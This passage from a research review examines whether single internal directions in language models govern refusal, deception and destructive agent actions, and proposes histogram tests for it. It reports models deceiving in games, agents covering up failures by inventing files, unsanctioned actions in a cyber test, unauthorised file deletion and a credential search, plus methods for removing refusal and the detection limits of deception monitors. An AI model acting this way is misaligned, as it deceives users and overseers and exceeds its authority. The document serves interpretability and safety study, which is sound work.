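in which no coefficient is negative, so it contains infinitely many directions. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some prompts that suppress refusal leave the harmfulness signal in place.

A cone of refusal directions is weak evidence that refusal has separate causes, because different vectors can steer a model in nearly the same way. The finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal is more informative. If a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, then harmfulness alone does not govern refusal, though the refusal direction still could.

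*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares refusal directions for 11 categories of request, including hate speech, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, repeated estimates for the same category had average cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, while different categories typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The differences between categories are therefore much larger than the estimation error.

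The main evidence that these directions all steer alike is not very informative for Gemma, because the researchers steered it so strongly that it refused at least 92% of both harmful and benign requests. But the directions also had similar effects at lower strengths. At settings where six of them made Gemma refuse 65 to 71% of benign requests, it refused 95 to 100% of harmful ones. Steering with small sets of sparse-autoencoder features associated with refusal had much stronger effects than steering with random sets of the same size, whose effects did not rise steadily with steering strength.

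Ablation gave far less uniform results. The table shows how many requests each model stopped refusing when the researchers removed one direction.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as human | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Over-refusal | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

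A single shared direction could produce much the same pattern, even though it looks like evidence for many separate mechanisms. Suppose u is the shared direction and v is an estimate of it from one category, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding αv raises the projection on u by 0.5α, so v steers refusal well if α is large enough. Removing v from an activation that lies along u leaves 1 − 0.5² = 75% of its projection on u, so most of the refusal signal remains. Averaging over many categories would give a better estimate of u, and removing that estimate would eliminate much more of the signal.

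The mixture still left 13 to 30% of the refusals, which could come from other causes or from remaining error in the estimate. The figures for individual directions also need caution. The researchers report elsewhere that removing a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the direction from their main safety dataset changed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the comparison above.

### Knowledge, safety and style

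Refusal directions found with different datasets can differ because of the datasets' topics and wording. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know and another asks for something unsafe. Each of these two prompts has a slightly edited version that the model should answer.

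In three models and a further-trained version of each, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. They diverged sharply only in the last layers, where the difference between them separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

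A classifier trained on safety refusals also classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63% of the safety cases correctly. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared part. But the difference could also arise if the second classifier ranked the prompts well and its threshold was in the wrong place. An AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, would distinguish these explanations.

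The shared direction is good evidence for a common component, but not much evidence that this component governs refusal, because Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended. This excluded the borderline cases where a second influence would be easiest to see.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, report stronger evidence that different kinds of refusal have separate causes. They compared Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to answer questions about itself, such as what its system prompt is. Disabling 250 sparse-autoencoder features associated with harmful requests cut refusal of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Disabling 250 features associated with questions about the model cut refusal of those questions from 100% to 35% and left refusal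 of harmful requests at 95%. Disabling random features changed neither rate.

Each test used only 10 to 20 prompts per category. On questions about the model itself, disabling the features mostly turned formal refusals into evasions and hardly changed how much Gemma disclosed. The evidence that the decision to refuse is controlled separately is therefore better for harmful requests than for these questions.

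Khindkar and Povarova also set each group of features to the average values it takes in its own category, this time on 50 benign questions. Gemma refused 8 (16%) with the first group and 7 (14%) with the second, compared with none in 150 trials with random features. These effects are specific but small. The unaltered Gemma refused every harmful request, so giving the first group its usual values for such requests reproduced only a small part of the behaviour. Either those features do not govern refusal, or the altered activation did not work like a natural one.

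In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests while Gemma responded to questions about itself. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the questions, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions gave at most 2.2. Some of what looks like a separate refusal mechanism may therefore affect only the explanation the model gives.

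### Written reasoning carries part of the decision

A reasoning model's chain of thought becomes part of the text that determines its answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how much this reasoning matters in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They steered the model towards compliance and varied what happened to its reasoning.

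| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39–43% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Regenerated under steering | 94% |
| No | Regenerated under steering | 48% |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the written reasoning partly determines whether the model refuses. Replacing the original reasoning raised compliance from 0% to 48%, with no steering while the model wrote its answers. Steering during the answer as well raised compliance to 94%, so the replaced text accounted for only part of the effect.

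Yang and colleagues also conclude that the original reasoning reinforces refusal, because compliance was higher without it. This comparison is less secure because the published conditions don't include an unsteered run without reasoning, so part of the 70% may come from removing the reasoning rather than from steering. They used one model with greedy decoding, and their automatic judge agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 test answers. That is accurate enough to trust the gap between 39% and 94%, but not the one between 39% and 43%.

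The results do not rule out a variable at the end of the request that governs refusal. The model has not written its reasoning at that point, so the probability of refusal is an average over all the reasoning it might produce. Once the reasoning exists, a governing variable must depend on what the model wrote. A projection measured before the reasoning can't, because it stays the same whichever chain of thought the model writes.

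### Controlling how an answer begins

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines questions that small models could not answer correctly and either refused or answered with made-up information. Steering Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly made 97% of its responses begin with typical refusal words, such as the start of "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest gave an answer. When Kazei supplied the opening words without steering, about a third of the responses ended as refusals. The steering direction therefore seems to act mainly through its effect on the first word.

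Steering the other way on 30 questions the model had refused produced mostly wrong answers, up to 77% of them. On questions it had originally answered correctly, at least 93% of its answers stayed correct. The direction therefore controls whether the model opens with a refusal, but steering along it doesn't remove or reveal the knowledge needed to answer.

The link between a response's opening and its outcome varies between models. In Gemma 2 2B, moderate steering turned 30 to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20% for random directions, and very strong steering turned 87% into refusals. This is another reason to judge complete answers. These results all concern refusals due to missing knowledge, and Kazei did not test whether the direction matches the one for safety refusals.

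### Many causes can act through one direction

Showing that refusal has several causes does not show that no single direction governs it. A harmful request, a missing fact and a question about the system prompt could each raise the same quantity r, and r could then settle whether the model refuses. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the strengths of these causes,

r = g(c₁, c₂, c₃) and p = f(r),

where p is the refusal probability. The direction governs refusal in this case, even though disabling one cause would stop only one kind of refusal. It fails to govern if some cause also has a route around it, so that

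p = f(r, c₂).

Much of the evidence fits the first equation. One direction per model was enough to turn refusal on and off in 13 models, knowledge and safety refusals share much of their direction, and removing a mixture of 11 categories eliminated most refusals of every kind. Even Khindkar and Povarova's separate groups of features could both contribute to a shared direction. The best evidence for the second equation is that refusal rates still differed between requests after researchers removed the direction. Those experiments all altered the activations, so deciding between the two equations requires a test on ordinary requests.

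### A histogram test for refusal

The closest published measurement appears to be by Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). They turned 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge into open questions and sampled ten answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7. The model refused about 10% of the time. They then grouped the questions by whether the model had refused zero, one to five, or six to ten times.

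The average cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction rose from one group to the next, reaching about 0.11 to 0.12 in the most-refused group, compared with 0.03 for benign prompts and 0.34 for openly harmful ones. When the prompt listed the options and asked for only a letter, the model almost never refused, and the similarity for the most-refused questions fell below 0.04. The similarity therefore tracked refusal across changes in both content and format, which is more than steering alone can show. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, which gave few refusals to compare.

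Epifantsev and colleagues report averages for groups with similar refusal rates, which would rise in the same way if the direction were only one of two influences, as in the earlier example with r and z. The missing test is the matching test, applied to borderline requests:

1. Estimate the refusal direction from a separate set of prompts.
2. Collect several thousand borderline requests of different kinds, such as questions about hazardous subjects, harmless tasks involving alarming text, fictional scenes and requests for professional advice.
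3. Use some of them as a pilot to find the projection at which the average refusal rate is about one half, then set those requests aside.
4. From the rest, choose 200 requests in a narrow band around that projection, with equal numbers of each kind.
5. Sample 20 complete answers to each request and plot the estimated refusal probabilities.
6. Repeat at a lower and a higher projection.

One histogram takes 1.2 million tokens if each answer is 300 tokens long. The averages from Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that the band should lie well below the values typical of openly harmful requests, which a model refuses almost every time.

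The table shows what different explanations predict when the average refusal rate is one half.

| What determines refusal | Refusal probabilities in the band | Observed spread, 20 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| The direction alone, whatever feeds it | All 50% | 0.112 |
| The direction and many smaller influences | Spread evenly from 20% to 80% | 0.202 |
| The direction and the kind of request | Half at 20%, half at 80% | 0.313 |
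| Something else, at this projection | Half near 0%, half near 100% | 0.500 |

With 200 requests, the sampling error in the observed spread is at most about 5%, which is small enough to distinguish these cases easily. The percentages in the two middle rows are illustrative, and a real histogram could fall anywhere between the first and last rows. A narrow peak would support a single direction even if several causes influence it.

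If the histogram is wide, plotting each kind of request separately would show whether the kind explains the spread. The over-refusal results suggest, for example, that the model refuses dangerous questions more often than harmless translations with the same projection. The harmfulness direction would be an obvious second variable to try.

The judge's accuracy needs to be checked separately on each kind of request, because if its error rate differs between them, that alone could produce the same separation. Yang and colleagues found that searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" detected only 36% of a reasoning model's refusals.

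If the histogram is narrow, the researcher should then check that steering requests with lower projections into the band raises each one's refusal probability to about one half. In a reasoning model, the researcher should run the test at the end of the request, with new reasoning for every sample, and again at the end of the reasoning. A direction could pass at the first point and fail at the second if the written reasoning affects the answer in ways the projection does not capture.

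## Has any internal variable been shown to govern deception?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether an internal variable governs deception, although several variables predict it and some change how often it happens. Such a test needs a rule for deciding which answers are deceptive. This rule is harder to write than one for refusal because a false answer can be a lie, a mistake or a result of random sampling.

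### What counts as deception

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the problem using a machine that flips two coins. The first determines whether the machine trades on insider information, and the second determines whether it admits this. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it. This looks like deceit, even though the second coin flip is independent of the first and of what anyone believes.

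Random sampling can have a similar effect in language models. Shkolnikov showed two open models a factual log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. When the sampling settings allowed false answers, about one in five sampled answers was false, even though the models often gave the true answer a higher probability. Measuring the probability of a false answer captures this 20% rate, which a single sample can't, but it doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes.

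A stricter test varies what the listener already knows. In a simulated trading task, Shkolnikov told each model either that its manager knew nothing about the source of a trade or that she had already read the insider tip. Concealing the tip misleads only the uninformed manager. The models' preference for concealment was higher when the manager was uninformed, by 33 percentage points in Gemma 4 26B and 13 in Qwen 3.6 27B, so the chance to mislead someone affected the answer. The effect depended heavily on wording, and in Gemma it was 59 points for positively framed questions and 8 for negatively framed ones.

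Most studies label only whether a statement was false or whether the model took an action defined as deceptive. These labels are enough for a histogram test, but the test's conclusion then applies to the labelled act, not to the model's intent.

### Five settings in which deception pays

Merrill and Srivastava measured the largest set of deception probabilities. They placed four reasoning models (three distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss-20b) in games where deception serves the goal in the prompt, but the prompt never asks for it. A program assigns the labels from the state of the game, without a judge.

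| Setting | The model's role | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Plays cards face down and announces their rank | At least one card doesn't match |
| Maze | Guides an explorer, and earns more if the route is longer | The recommended move is not on a shortest path |
| Investment | Advises a client and earns commission | Recommending the option that pays the most commission and is worst for the client |
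| Car sales | Answers a buyer's question about a known defect | Choosing to conceal the defect |
| Job offer | Replies to a written offer | Claiming a better offer that doesn't exist |

For each scenario, they sampled several answers and kept one honest and one deceptive reasoning trace, which gave them about 100,000 traces. They cut each trace at the ends of selected sentences and resampled 50 continuations from each cut. They call a sentence a commitment point if it changes the probability of deception by more than 0.3. This threshold is about three standard errors, so noise alone should produce few commitment points.

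The share of deceptive traces with an upward jump of this size was 16.0% in gpt-oss-20b, 26.1% in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 40.6% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 58.2% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On average, the first jump came 57 to 67% of the way through the reasoning. The setting mattered even more than the model. The share was 81.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in the maze but 2.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in the job negotiation. In traces without a jump, the probability must have started high or climbed in smaller steps, so these models do not always come to deceive through a single decisive sentence.

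People can often see the commitment in the text. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowd workers excerpts from traces that ended in deception. When the excerpt stopped just before the committing sentence, the majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and otherwise found the outcome unclear. When it included the sentence, the majority predicted deception in 78.7%.

### Predicting the commitment

Merrill and Srivastava then trained classifiers on four settings and tested how well they recognised upward commitment points in the fifth. Classifiers that used only counts of words and word pairs were close to chance, with a best AUROC of 0.544. Final-layer activations scored 0.645 to 0.714, and features describing the model's attention scored 0.641 to 0.729. The best combination reached 0.755. The most useful attention features measured how strongly the end of a sentence attends to that sentence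 rather than to earlier text, and how this changes from one sentence to the next.

The poor result for words shows only that vocabulary doesn't carry over from card games to car sales. The text still contains the information, since the crowd workers could find it by reading.

Classifiers that saw the change in activations between sentences scored only 0.59 to 0.70 at finding commitment points. This is weak evidence against one kind of governing variable, a direction in the final layer that tracks the probability of deception in the same way in every setting. The value of such a direction would change sharply at every commitment point, so the classifiers should have found those points easily. However, they used compressed activations from one layer, so the compression may have discarded the direction, or it may exist in an earlier layer.

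### Patching and steering at the commitment point

To find out which components matter, Merrill and Srivastava paired each committing sentence with an honest continuation of the same prefix. They ran the model on the deceptive sentence, replaced the outputs of some attention heads with those from the honest continuation, and measured how much the deceptive sentence's probability fell. They chose the heads using Bluff alone, picking the smallest set they tried that at least halved the sentence's average probability per token. They then patched the same heads in the other settings.

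The table shows the reduction in those unseen settings, along with three of the controls. One control patches random heads. The other two intervene on the chosen heads. One copies in activations from unrelated deceptive sentences, and the other adds a direction that points from honesty to deception.

| Model | Heads patched | Honest source | Random heads | Unrelated deceptive source | Deceptive direction |
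|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.8% | 30.7% | 3.1% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3.3% | 48.2% | 11.4% | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.1% | 52.8% | 12.6% | 18.7% | 10.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.3% | 77.3% | 28.8% | 69.1% | 50.6% |

The chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones, even in settings not used to choose them, but it is less clear that they carry a decision to deceive. In gpt-oss-20b, activations from unrelated *deceptive* sentences had about nine-tenths as much effect as honest ones. Merrill and Srivastava attribute this to measuring the probability of one exact sentence, which almost any foreign activation will disturb. This explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the main result, because the honest continuation has different words too. A better control would copy activations from a differently worded deceptive continuation of the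 same prefix. If this reduced the probability just as much, the heads would be carrying the wording rather than the decision.

The brief steering experiment described earlier, which lowered deception from 63.0% to 51.9%, counts deceptive outcomes instead, so it is better evidence of control. Merrill and Srivastava steered the same heads of the 7B Qwen model, starting from ten prefixes in each of five settings, and deception fell in all five. The heads therefore have some control over deception, but this brief steering left most of what determined the outcome unchanged.

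Merrill and Srivastava say that their settings are stylised and that their labels record acts, not intentions. The maze is the weakest case, because any move off a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model made a mistake. The prompt lists the shortest directions, so the guide doesn't have to work them out, but a small model can still misread the list.

### A direction that detects lies but doesn't produce them

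*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a variable that seems to predict deception without controlling it. In most experiments, the model lies because the prompt sets up a role-play in which a false answer is correct. A probe trained on one family of models distinguished lies from honest answers in two other families, with an average AUROC of 0.933.

Nyoma tested causation in Qwen2.5-1.5B by taking the average difference between activations for lies and for honest answers, then adding it while the model answered eight factual questions. All eight answers flipped by a loose standard, which required only that the correct word disappear. But the new answers were mostly nonsense, such as "Snowfall" for Everest, and none was a plausible false answer. Subtracting the difference while the model told eight lies never restored the truth. Nyoma concludes that deception can be detected in the activations but not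 controlled by editing them.

The experiment is too small to support this conclusion. Zero successes in eight attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters may behave differently from larger ones. The 0.933 is also a result for the probe, which was built differently from the steering direction. To compare models of different sizes, Nyoma trained the probe on each activation's similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. The steering direction came from raw activations in a single model.

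The direction may also represent role-play more than lying, which would explain the fictional-sounding answers. When Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts to match the lying ones, the probe still transferred between two of the model families but failed on pairs involving Phi-3. *Rift* also reports a small exception to its own claim in a separate experiment on GPT-2 Small, which was trained to lie when given a trigger. Steering that model towards honesty raised its average number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20.

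*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which internal directions substantially controlled fabrication. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct responded to scenarios that gave it an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for fabrication, and agreed with human labels on 85% of 120 test replies. Adding a direction derived from instructed lies raised the average score from 6.2 to 84.8, and subtracting it lowered the average to 1.3. Adding a direction derived from uninstructed lies raised the average only to 45.9.

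Luikham also tested steering on the scenarios in which the unsteered model had fabricated something. Subtracting the instructed direction made the model's answers honest in 97% of them, and subtracting the uninstructed direction did so in 86%, compared with an average of 35% for six random directions. These percentages seem to come from only 29 scenarios, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

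### Where to read and where to steer

The token position where probes detect deception best is not always the best source of directions for steering it. Luikham's probes for uninstructed deception had an AUROC of 0.981 when applied to the response but only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, yet the most effective steering directions came from that last prompt token.

A variable at the end of the prompt can govern the outcome and still have a low AUROC. If the model samples its answers, each label is a single random draw, and the variable can predict only the probability of deception. If every prompt led to deception half the time, even a perfect variable would score 0.5. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would score 0.83. A histogram test avoids this limit because it compares probabilities instead of single outcomes.

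Bajwa and Poesio looked for a similar gap between the best layers for detection and for steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found one for recognising high-stakes situations and for sycophancy, where detection worked best at layers 20 and 19 respectively, and steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. They found no such gap for deception, where the best detection layer, 12, lies inside the best steering block, layers 11 to 15. They steered only honest examples, so they tested whether a direction induces deception but not whether it removes it.

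### Agents that hide their failures

Deception also occurs in agents that work through a task in many steps. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agent could report the problem or cover it up, perhaps by inventing the file. A detector that read the agent's activations before the agent did either had an AUROC of 0.894, and one that ignored the last seven steps did just as well.

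Li and colleagues then steered the 264 runs that the detector flagged, pushing them towards honesty. Of the 216 that would have been deceptive, 121 (56%) became honest. But of the 48 that would have been honest, 13 (27%) became deceptive. Steering towards honesty shouldn't make honest runs deceptive if the direction controls only honesty. Some of the changes, both to honesty and to deception, may have happened because any disturbance can change a run that was close to going either way. Steering along a random direction would show how many, but Li and colleagues don't report doing this. They also ran the agent at temperature 0, so there are no outcome probabilities to show which runs were close.

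Detection can also use the activations of a model other than the agent, as when a separate model's activations predicted Llama's answers. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash detected falsifications in transcripts of tasks Gemini had carried out, with an AUROC of 0.979. However, that score overstates the probe's usefulness as a monitor. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

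### One kind of deception or several?

If different kinds of deception depend on different variables, no single direction can govern them all. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single general-purpose probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the results. The difference suggests that deception has several forms inside a model, though, as with refusal, these forms could still feed into one shared variable.

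Finding many variables that affect deception doesn't show that any of them governs it. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists 112 "deception features", each included because steering it changed whether a model revealed a secret key on at least one prompt. They can't all govern the behaviour separately unless they are near copies of one another. Each may be one influence among many, or steering it may disturb the model enough to change its answer.

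### The correctness direction

Some of the best-controlled steering evidence concerns correctness rather than honesty. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate right from wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then steered Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction on 617 held-out questions. Across the full range of steering strengths, the error rate moved by 9.1 percentage points, from 61% to 52%. A random direction moved it by −0.8 points, and a direction perpendicular to the probe's moved it by −0.3. Five other models gave similar results.

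The direction therefore has a specific but limited effect on correctness. Even with the strongest push towards correct answers, the model got more than half of the questions wrong. The direction is also not a lie detector, because a model may repeat a misconception without representing it as false.

Cho and colleagues also erased the direction, which left a probe no better than chance at detecting correct answers. This shows that the probe depends on the direction, but not that the model does. They tried distributed alignment search too, the only one of their methods that limits how many dimensions carry the effect. It worked best with one to five dimensions, depending on the model.

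The direction a probe finds also depends on the questions used to train it. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, and on a fourth, HaluEval, they did worse than chance. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one (cosine 0.08). A direction found with one set of questions is therefore unlikely to govern correctness in general, and a deception direction could be limited in the same way.

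### A histogram test for deception

Merrill and Srivastava's corpus already contains the outcome probabilities, the part of a histogram test that takes the most compute. Estimating them took 91.5 billion generated tokens. The four models are open, so a researcher with a candidate direction could compute its value for each stored prefix in one pass. Each model and setting has roughly 70,000 prefixes from 5,000 traces. Using one prefix per trace would avoid counting nearly identical texts many times.

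A matching test on these prefixes would need no new sampling. With 50 continuations per prefix and an average of one half, sampling noise alone gives a spread of 0.071. Peters's minimum standard corresponds to 0.164. A much wider spread would rule the candidate out, because a governing variable must give matching probabilities however the prefixes are selected.

The stored prefixes can't show how badly a candidate fails in ordinary use, since they are not a fair sample of what the models write. The search concentrated on places where the probability changes sharply. It also followed the largest *observed* jumps, so the estimates will tend to be too low just before a jump and too high just after it. In addition, half of the traces are deceptive by design. If the model deceives with probability P in some scenario, keeping equal numbers of honest and deceptive traces multiplies the frequency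 of a prefix with deception probability p by

½[p/P + (1 − p)/(1 − P)].

When P is 0.5, this factor equals 1 and leaves the frequencies unchanged. When P is 0.1, prefixes with p = 0.9 become 4.6 times as common, while those with p = 0.1 keep their natural frequency. Dividing by this factor would correct the imbalance, but it would not restore the scenarios that Merrill and Srivastava dropped because every sampled answer was honest or every one was deceptive.

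Any candidate that passes this first check needs a new test, which can follow the procedure for refusal with a few changes. The researcher would estimate the direction from four of the settings, for example by taking the average activation at sentence ends where the probability of deception is high and subtracting the average where it is low. In the fifth setting, the researcher would generate new traces, keep them all regardless of outcome, and cut each one at a randomly chosen sentence end. The program would label the continuations, so the test needs no judge. The researcher would then repeat the whole procedure with each of the other settings held out.

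One histogram would take about 4.5 million tokens (200 prefixes, each with 50 continuations of about 450 tokens), a tiny fraction of what the corpus required. To combine the new data with the original data, the researcher would need to match the original sampling settings, which is difficult because Merrill and Srivastava give the temperature as 0.7 in their main text and 0.5 in an appendix.

Researchers should plot a separate histogram for each setting before pooling the data. Suppose that, at the same value of the direction, every Bluff prefix leads to deception 30% of the time and every car-sales prefix 70% of the time. Each histogram would be narrow, with a spread of 0.065, but the pooled one would have a spread of 0.210. The direction would govern deception within each setting, but a developer could not use one threshold for both. The maze needs particular care, because there is no reason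 to expect a direction that governs deliberate misdirection to govern mistakes too.

If the histograms are narrow, the researcher would still need to use steering to rule out an unread copy, as in the refusal test. Shkolnikov's manipulation could then help show what the direction represents. In the car-sales setting, the researcher could add a line to the prompt saying that the buyer has already read a mechanic's report on the defect, and generate new traces. Suppose concealment becomes less common. If the direction's value also falls, the direction responds to the chance of misleading someone. If the value stays the same, the direction doesn't reflect the listener's knowledge, and prefixes with the same value will have different probabilities of concealment in the two versions.

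## Which internal variables drive goal-directed and destructive actions?

A refusal usually takes one request and one answer, whereas an AI agent may take dozens of harmless steps, such as reading files and running commands, before the action that matters. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate also doesn't show at which step a run went wrong.

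Agents also have more possible outcomes. An agent can finish the task properly, ask the user for help, give up, cheat or cause damage, so a researcher has to decide which of these count as the two end states.

Goals add a further difficulty, because a single run rarely reveals one. An agent that deletes a user's files might be removing an obstacle to its task, or it might have misread the instructions. Evidence for a goal comes from comparing situations, since the behaviour should change when the route to the goal changes. A goal variable g therefore cannot settle the outcome by itself. At best,

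p(s) = f(g(s), e(s)),

where e(s) describes the relevant features of the situation. A matching test has to hold these features fixed as well, or the histogram will be wide even if g represents the goal perfectly.

### Moving a target in a maze

In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues studied an easily observed goal in a small network that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Watching the mouse in training would not have been enough to tell these two goals apart.

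The researchers found eleven channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, that tracked the cheese's position. When they edited these channels to mark a different square, the mouse often headed there instead. The channels therefore only partly control the mouse's destination. They track the cheese even when the mouse heads for the corner, and the maze's walls also affect where it goes.

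### Destructive actions in real coding sessions

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the safety and capabilities report released with the model, describes the closest experiment on a leading language model. Anthropic studied actions that were hard or impossible to reverse and that the user had not adequately authorised, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete or changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question.

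The researchers took transcripts of real coding sessions by Anthropic staff, cut each one just before a destructive action, and resampled the continuation. The model could act immediately or write reasoning first. Reasoning generally made a destructive action less likely.

They then repeated the resampling while steering with many candidate vectors. They found emotion vectors by contrasting activations on stories whose characters feel different emotions, and persona vectors by contrasting activations on prompts that gave the model different personalities. Three groups of vectors had reliable effects. The researchers also measured the same vectors in unsteered transcripts, comparing the steps before a destructive action with the steps before harmless reasoning in otherwise similar transcripts.

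| Vectors | Effect of adding them on reasoning | Effect on destructive actions | Natural level before destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More | Higher |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer | Lower |
| Rigour, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer | Lower |

Anthropic found the emotion results somewhat unexpected. It tentatively suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think, as in human rumination. But the effect could instead depend on how agitated the emotion is, since "peaceful" and "relaxed" are calm states, while frustration and paranoia are agitated ones. Steering with joyful excitement and with quiet sadness would help separate the two explanations.

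### Why the two kinds of evidence help each other

Steering alone could have changed behavior through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, and the comparison without steering could have found a copy of the information that the model doesn't use. Both explanations are less likely because the two tests agree in direction for all three groups. The researchers chose these groups from a large panel by their steering effects, so the unsteered comparison also helps rule out that they were selected by chance.

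However, the agreement concerns only the direction of the effects. If steering needed much larger changes than occur naturally, as in the experiment with shuffled examples, natural variation in these vectors would explain very little of the behaviour.

In the unsteered comparison, one set of transcripts also continues with a destructive action and the other with harmless reasoning, so the sets differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model reasons or acts. The vectors might therefore indicate only whether the model is about to reason. Adding transcripts in which the model immediately takes a harmless action would separate the two differences.

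Reasoning may in fact carry most of the effect. If t is the probability that the model reasons first, the probability of a destructive action is

p = t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₀,

where d₁ is the probability of a destructive action after reasoning and d₀ is the probability without it. Suppose d₁ is 10% and d₀ is 50%. A vector that lowers t from 60% to 30% then raises p from 26% to 38%, even if it has no other effect on the choice. To find out whether the vectors do anything else, a researcher could require reasoning in every continuation, then forbid it in every continuation, and steer in both conditions.

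These results are also averages, so they can't show whether two sessions with the same level of rigour are equally likely to end badly. Three groups of vectors had an effect, which suggests that no single group governs the behaviour. All three could still act through one quantity, such as t, the tendency to reason first, just as several causes of refusal could act through one direction. But t would not govern destructive actions either if d₁ and d₀ vary from session to session, as they probably do when one session offers an easy destructive shortcut and another doesn't.

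A matching test would settle this for any chosen vector. Anthropic already has the resampling procedure, but its transcripts would be a poor sample because they all led to a destructive action. A researcher would need new sessions in which the model meets an obstacle, and would cut them before randomly chosen actions, regardless of what the model did next. The rest would follow the procedure for refusal, with 20 continuations from each of 200 prefixes. If each continuation stops after the next action and averages 1,000 tokens, one histogram takes four million tokens.

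### A feature that suppresses an action in both directions

In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview searched for login credentials that the user had not given it. Anthropic found a sparse-autoencoder feature, labelled "unsafe and risky code", that was active during the search. Strengthening the feature made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse to continue, although one would expect strengthening it to encourage the search. Weakening the feature also suppressed the search, but in that case the model did not consider searching at all and worked on the task by ordinary means.

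In other settings, moderate strengthening made the unwanted action more common and further strengthening made it less common. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both an action and a negative judgement of it. At low strength the feature brings the action into play, and at high strength the negative judgement leads to refusal. In a simple version of this account,

p(z) = c(z)[1 − r(z)],

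where z is the strength of the feature, c is the chance that the model considers the action, and r is the chance that it then refuses. Suppose c rises from 10% to 80% to 100% as z increases, while r rises from 0% to 10% to 95%. The action's probability is then 10%, 72% and 5%.

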